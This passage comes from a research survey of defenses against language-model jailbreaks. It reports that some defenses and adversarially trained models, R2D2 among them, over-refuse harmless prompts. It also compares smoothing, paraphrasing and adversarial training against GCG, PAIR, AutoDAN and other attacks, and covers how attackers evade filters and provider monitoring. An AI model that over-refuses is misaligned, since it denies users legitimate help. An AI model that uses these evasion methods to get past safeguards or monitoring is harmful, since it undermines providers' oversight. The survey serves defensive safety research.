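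where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it does so only 37% of the time, slightly less than a single copy would. Voting amplifies whatever the individual copies tend to do, so the guarantee depends on the suffix being fragile.

Fluent jailbreaks are not fragile in this way because their effect comes from the meaning of the whole prompt, which survives a few wrong letters. α is therefore close to zero. When Pratap and colleagues tested such prompts on six open models, character-level changes raised the attack success rate above the rate without a defense, possibly because the misspellings made the harmful content harder to recognize.

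SmoothLLM offers no gradient to follow, which limited Robey and colleagues' adaptive test. They optimized GCG suffixes against a stand-in that has a gradient, then used them on SmoothLLM, where they did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This shows only that suffixes optimized on one stand-in transferred poorly. A better approximation might produce a stronger attack, as it did against image defenses.

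SmoothLLM needs N answers for every prompt. Robey and colleagues point out that N is typically no more than 20, while GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make one suffix. But an attacker can reuse a successful suffix on many requests, whereas the defender must run the extra copies on all traffic. SmoothLLM also makes answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

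### Smoothing with paraphrases instead of typos

Semantic smoothing, which Ji and colleagues proposed in the paper on suffix meanings, keeps the vote but replaces random typos with changes that preserve meaning. The seven changes are correcting spelling, changing verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small trained network chooses among them for each prompt. It learned to choose summarizing or reformatting for likely attacks and light edits for harmless prompts.

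Ji and colleagues compared it with the earlier defenses on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-3.5-turbo as judge. Besides GCG they used two attacks that produce fluent text. In PAIR, a language model writes a jailbreak and revises it according to the target's replies, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. In the adaptive tests the attack ran directly against the defended model. These are the results for Vicuna-13B:

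| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Adaptive PAIR | Adaptive AutoDAN | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 86.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM (replacement) | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 84.4% |

The success rates with no defense differ between the two kinds of test, so each column is best read on its own. Of the defenses in the table, semantic smoothing gave the best protection against fluent attacks, and it reduced answer quality only slightly on this model. Erase-and-check, a defense that deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains for harm, let through fewer PAIR attacks of both kinds and only 2% of the ordinary AutoDAN attacks, but it lowered the win rate to 62.8%. Answer quality fell more on Llama-2-7B, where the win rate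 dropped from 90.4% to 81.9%.

The adaptive PAIR column also bears on the question that Jain and colleagues left open. PAIR needs only the defended system's replies, not the paraphraser's weights, and paraphrasing lowered its success rate by just six percentage points. Keeping the paraphraser secret therefore gave Vicuna little protection against an attacker who could query it repeatedly. Ji and colleagues did not run an adaptive GCG attack, so the result does not show how well optimized suffixes would work.

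Researchers are still working on smoothing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing (2026)* presents a newer version. Its adaptive tests also use only PAIR, on the grounds that only black-box methods can adapt to the defense. This is a risky assumption given the history of image defenses.

### Comparisons on newer models

Newer models refuse more by themselves, which changes what a defense can add. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a September review of jailbreak security, tested 16 defenses on models placed inside an agent, a program in which the model can call tools and store memories. One experiment used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, with no jailbreak attached. Another applied nine jailbreak methods to 50 AdvBench requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

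| Measure | No defense | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: harmful prompts answered | 2.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 8.0% | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| XSTest: all prompts handled correctly | 94.4% | 78.4% | 90.7% |
| XSTest: mean response time | 13.6 s | 41.5 s | 59.3 s |
| AdvBench: mean success of nine jailbreaks | 34.0% | 0.67% | 20.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts that the model rightly answered or rightly refused, not a measure of its knowledge. It fell from 94% to 78% mostly because the model refused about 60 more harmless prompts in full or in part. XSTest consists of borderline cases, so the over-refusal rate of 33% would be lower in everyday traffic. Paraphrasing also raised over-refusal on Qwen3.5-4B, from 2.4% to 18.8%.

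Paraphrasing did very well against actual jailbreaks. It reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to zero, while SmoothLLM reduced it only to 48%. GCG hardly affects these averages, because its success rate was 0% on the undefended model and with paraphrasing, and 2% with SmoothLLM. The review therefore provides little evidence about defending against GCG, the attack that paraphrasing and SmoothLLM were first meant to stop. Some of the improvement may come from the general rise in refusals.

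Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested six open models on XSTest, again without jailbreaks. When each model paraphrased its own prompts, five of the six answered more harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B the rate rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. Retokenization raised the rate on four models, including from 18% to 33% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This fits the 2023 observation that unusual tokens weaken refusals. SmoothLLM left the rate about the same or lower on all six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase preserves harmful intent. That alone would leave the rate unchanged, so the rewording probably also softens the blunt terms that prompt a refusal.

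Unlike Mia and colleagues, they found that self-paraphrasing often kept refusals of harmless prompts low. The set-ups differ too much to identify why their results disagree, but both groups found more harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B when nobody was attacking it.

A smaller test suggests that the effect of paraphrasing varies by model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B with paraphrasing but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. They used only 20 prompts per model, none from GCG, so the Mistral increase amounts to two prompts. Their scoring rule also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which may have inflated the Llama baseline.

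Encoded requests remain difficult for these defenses. *Blind, Not Weak (2026)* tested a version of semantic smoothing that only summarizes, using models that read both images and text. It still let 81% of harmful behaviors through, and nearly all of its benefit came from stopping one of the attacks tested.

Jain and colleagues had proposed paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags, which would leave most harmless prompts unchanged. But in Mia and colleagues' test, paraphrasing helped most against AutoDAN and other attacks without gibberish suffixes. The filter would miss many of these attacks, so they would reach the model without being paraphrased.

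## Adversarial training and the cost of generating attacks

Filtering and paraphrasing leave the model unchanged. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the response it should have given. This had been the most effective defense for image classifiers, but in the 2023 study it was the least effective for language models.

### A search inside every training step

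Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is the correct output, δ is a change an attacker could make to the input, and L is the loss of the model f_θ. E stands for the average over the training data. The inner search finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer update adjusts the model to lower its loss on the changed input. The adjusted model has different weak points, so the search has to run again at the next training step, and a slow attack slows down all of training.

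Attacks on image classifiers are fast enough to generate during adversarial training. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can produce an attack, and that even strong training schemes use fewer than ten per step. A single GCG suffix could take hours, even on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues estimate that attacking a language model takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier.

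Choosing which training examples to attack is also harder for chatbots than for image classifiers. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an attack, so its correct label stays the same and developers can use any training image. Most of a chatbot's training data consists of harmless requests, which the model should answer with or without an adversarial suffix, so there is nothing to jailbreak. But if developers train only on harmful requests, with refusals as the correct answers, the model soon refuses everything.

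### The substitute used in 2023

Running GCG during training required too much compute for Jain and colleagues, so they used prompts that people had written to try to provoke harmful answers, taken from an Anthropic dataset. They mixed these prompts into the Alpaca dataset, a collection of mostly harmless instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the mixture. The target reply to each harmful prompt was an apology and a refusal.

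| Starting model | Share of harmful prompts | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmful requests answered, no suffix | Harmful requests answered, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0 | 3 epochs | 48.51% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 3 epochs | 44.97% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 500 steps | 47.39% | 89% | 95% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last run continued training the model from the first run. Neither mixture lowered the attack's success rate by more than one percentage point.

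The results without a suffix explain much of this. Even the best of the three models answered 89% of plain harmful requests, so it had barely learned to refuse. A suffix works by preventing refusals, so it could change few of these models' answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether well-trained refusals would withstand GCG.

Jain and colleagues also tried a stronger update, which raised the probability of the refusal and lowered the probability of the harmful answer in the dataset. When 20% of the training prompts were harmful, the model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. They did not report attack results because the model was unusable. The repetition probably occurred because the log probability of an answer can fall without limit, so the update has no natural stopping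 point.

None of these runs included an inner search for attacks. They used prompts that people had already written against other models, without optimized suffixes. Jain and colleagues presented the experiment as an attempt to avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training, so its failure shows only that this approximation did not work.

### GCG in the training loop

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran the missing experiment five months later. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), attacks the model with GCG throughout training. Optimizing one suffix took them 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU, so they avoided starting each search from scratch. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts with attack suffixes. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight prompts, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model (a full search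 takes 500), and then updates the model. To keep the attacks varied, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates.

If t is the agreeable opening that GCG tries to elicit and r is a fixed refusal, the model learns by minimizing

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_SFT

The first term pushes the model away from the agreeable opening. It approaches zero as the opening becomes improbable, which gives it the stopping point that the 2023 update lacked. The second term pushes the model towards the refusal. L_SFT is the ordinary training loss on a set of conversations, which keeps the model useful.

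Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, which both have extensive safety training. For GCG, this reverses the 2023 finding. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and the related method TAP. Averaged over all attacks, both Llama 2 models were still harder to jailbreak than the adversarially trained one. Jain and colleagues had warned that an attacker could get around adversarial training by switching to another kind of attack.

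The R2D2 model seemed to lose little general ability. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model, scored 6.5. But R2D2 had a more serious fault that did not show up on MT-Bench. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that it refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The model had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, which are typical of the harmful prompts in its training data. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 harmless requests phrased as blunt commands.

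### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues set out to make the inner search cheaper. A language model converts each token to an embedding, a vector of numbers, before it does anything else. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), leaves the tokens alone and shifts these vectors slightly, which makes the search continuous again, as it is for images. It takes ten steps of the form

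δ ← δ + α sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

where ŷ is the harmful reply, α is the step size, and δ must stay within a small distance of zero. The outer update then makes a refusal more likely and ŷ less likely, with a cut-off on both.

Much of the resistance to shifted embeddings carried over to real jailbreaks, even though most shifted embeddings do not correspond to any text that a user could type. CAT lowered the average success of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on every model tested, although PAIR remained effective against two of them. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a model with CAPO, a variant of CAT, but without the perturbations. It became no more robust, so the improvement came from the perturbations and not from the extra fine-tuning.

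They report that a full R2D2 run takes 299 times as much computation as one with CAPO. That figure assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps and eight suffixes per step, the same calculation gives a factor of about 19. The saving is still large, and it partly answers the third question Jain and colleagues left open, whether anyone could find a workable approximation to adversarial training.

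### Training on more kinds of attack

CAT protects a model near the prompts in its training data, but a reworded request may lie far from them. *MixAT* therefore combines the two kinds of attack by rewriting a harmful request in a persuasive style and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. The table shows its results for Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. PAP is the attack that rewrites requests persuasively, and "any method" counts a request as broken if the bare request or any of six attacks worked. The harmless prompts come from XSTest.

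| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Any method | Harmless prompts answered | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 25% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 and CAT both did well against GCG, but for at least two thirds of the requests, at least one attack method still worked against each model. MixAT removed most of this vulnerability for less money, but it answered far fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model. The loss was worse on Llama3-8B, where MixAT lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 98% to 40%. Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the results vary between experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example,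 measured PAIR's success against R2D2 at 40% rather than 7.5%.

*MixAT* also tests the shortcut that the 2023 study took. In one version, all the training attacks were generated against the original model before training began, so they did not adapt as the model changed. This roughly doubled the share of requests that at least one attack method could break. On Zephyr-7B the share was 25% instead of 12.5%, and on Llama3-8B it was 52.5% instead of 25%. (The text gives 12.5% for the standard version on Zephyr-7B, but the results table gives 15%.) Training on fixed attacks was still much better than no adversarial training.

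The strongest results so far come from Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They observe that adversarially trained models may refuse an elaborate optimized attack but answer the same request in another language or in the past tense. They think this happens because training covers the neighborhood of each example thoroughly but includes too few examples. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds examples using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful reply, the model generates prompts that might naturally have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, kept the 16 most effective, and ran CAT on those.

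They tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests with five attacks, one of which uses a diffusion model:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded in 18% of cases with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT. DAT again reduced the share of harmless prompts answered, from 74.8% to 46.4%.

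Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts by the same technique as DAT's training data. The results for Llama3-8B imply that the other four attacks together succeeded on between 8% and 18% of requests after DAT, and between 13% and 17% after CAT. DAT is clearly better against natural-sounding prompts of the kind used in its training, but its advantage against an unfamiliar attack is less certain.

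Even with continuous attacks, the inner search still takes most of the computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, a relative of CAT that perturbs the model's inner layers. They generated the attacks on a pruned copy of the model and updated only a tiny share of its parameters. In their experiments, which used classifiers rather than chatbots, this saved 29.6% of the computation per step but moderately reduced robustness.

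### Is a more expensive attack a form of security?

In 2023, text attacks took so much computation to generate that developers could not produce them during adversarial training. The same limit helped filters, because attackers could not also satisfy a second objective such as low perplexity. Jain and colleagues concluded that a defense that "dramatically increases" the attacker's computational budget "is of value", and they proposed limiting that budget in tests.

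Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reject that limit. Their adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, where an attack would need more computation than current technology can supply. But they argue that a defense does not provide that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours. They still see a limited use for filters, which are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

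Nasr and colleagues distinguish training on fixed attacks from training on fresh ones, as the *MixAT* experiment does. They defeated three defenses trained on attacks, and they hold that only attacks optimized inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness, and only against attacks of the same kind. R2D2, CAT, MixAT and DAT were not among the 12 defenses in the study, so their low attack success rates come from easier tests.

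The two groups are partly answering different questions. Jain and colleagues ask how much more computation an attack needs when a defense is in place, while Nasr and colleagues explicitly set computation aside and ask whether a determined attacker can succeed at all. A defense can therefore make attacks much harder to compute and still fail to stop a determined attacker.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained models of many sizes, mostly on simple classification tasks such as detecting spam. They measured how the computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate grew with the computation used for adversarial training. At every model size, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than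 to defend. That prediction is extrapolated from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and chatbots may behave differently.

The compute needed for an attack also depends on the optimizer, which can improve while the defense stays the same. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that AI agents had devised text optimizers that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, including against an adversarially trained model. This largely answers the last of the 2023 study's open questions, whether stronger text optimizers would appear. Security estimates based on 2023 optimizers are therefore out of date.

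For models that anyone can download, the evidence favors Nasr and colleagues. An attacker can leave out a filter or a paraphraser, so only defenses in the weights remain. The attacker can also test those weights privately as many times as their compute allows. Starting from Mazeika and colleagues' figure of 20 minutes per suffix, a sevenfold increase would bring the time to 2 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU. A windowed perplexity filter caused an increase of that size in a later test. A hundredfold increase would bring the time to 33 hours, or about four hours on eight GPUs. Reusing a successful suffix lowers the average time per attack, and fine-tuning the model to stop refusing may be easier still.

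The argument of Jain and colleagues is stronger for a monitored, closed service, mostly because of the monitoring rather than the computation an attack requires. Without the weights, an attacker has to send trial prompts to the provider, which can log them, look for patterns and close the account. Even if the attacker eventually evades a perplexity filter, the filter may still flag the earlier failed attempts. This protection is incomplete because an attacker can prepare suffixes privately on an open model before trying them on the closed one, and methods such as PAIR need few queries.

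Current closed models resist most automated attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that two automated methods succeeded on about 3% to 8% of harmful requests to three recent Anthropic models, and that sustained attacks still broke them reliably. The tests used hundreds of thousands of attempts. An ordinary attacker who sent that many would risk losing their account, but needs only one success. The value of making attacks harder on a closed service therefore depends on how many attempts the provider allows before it intervenes, which none of these studies measured.
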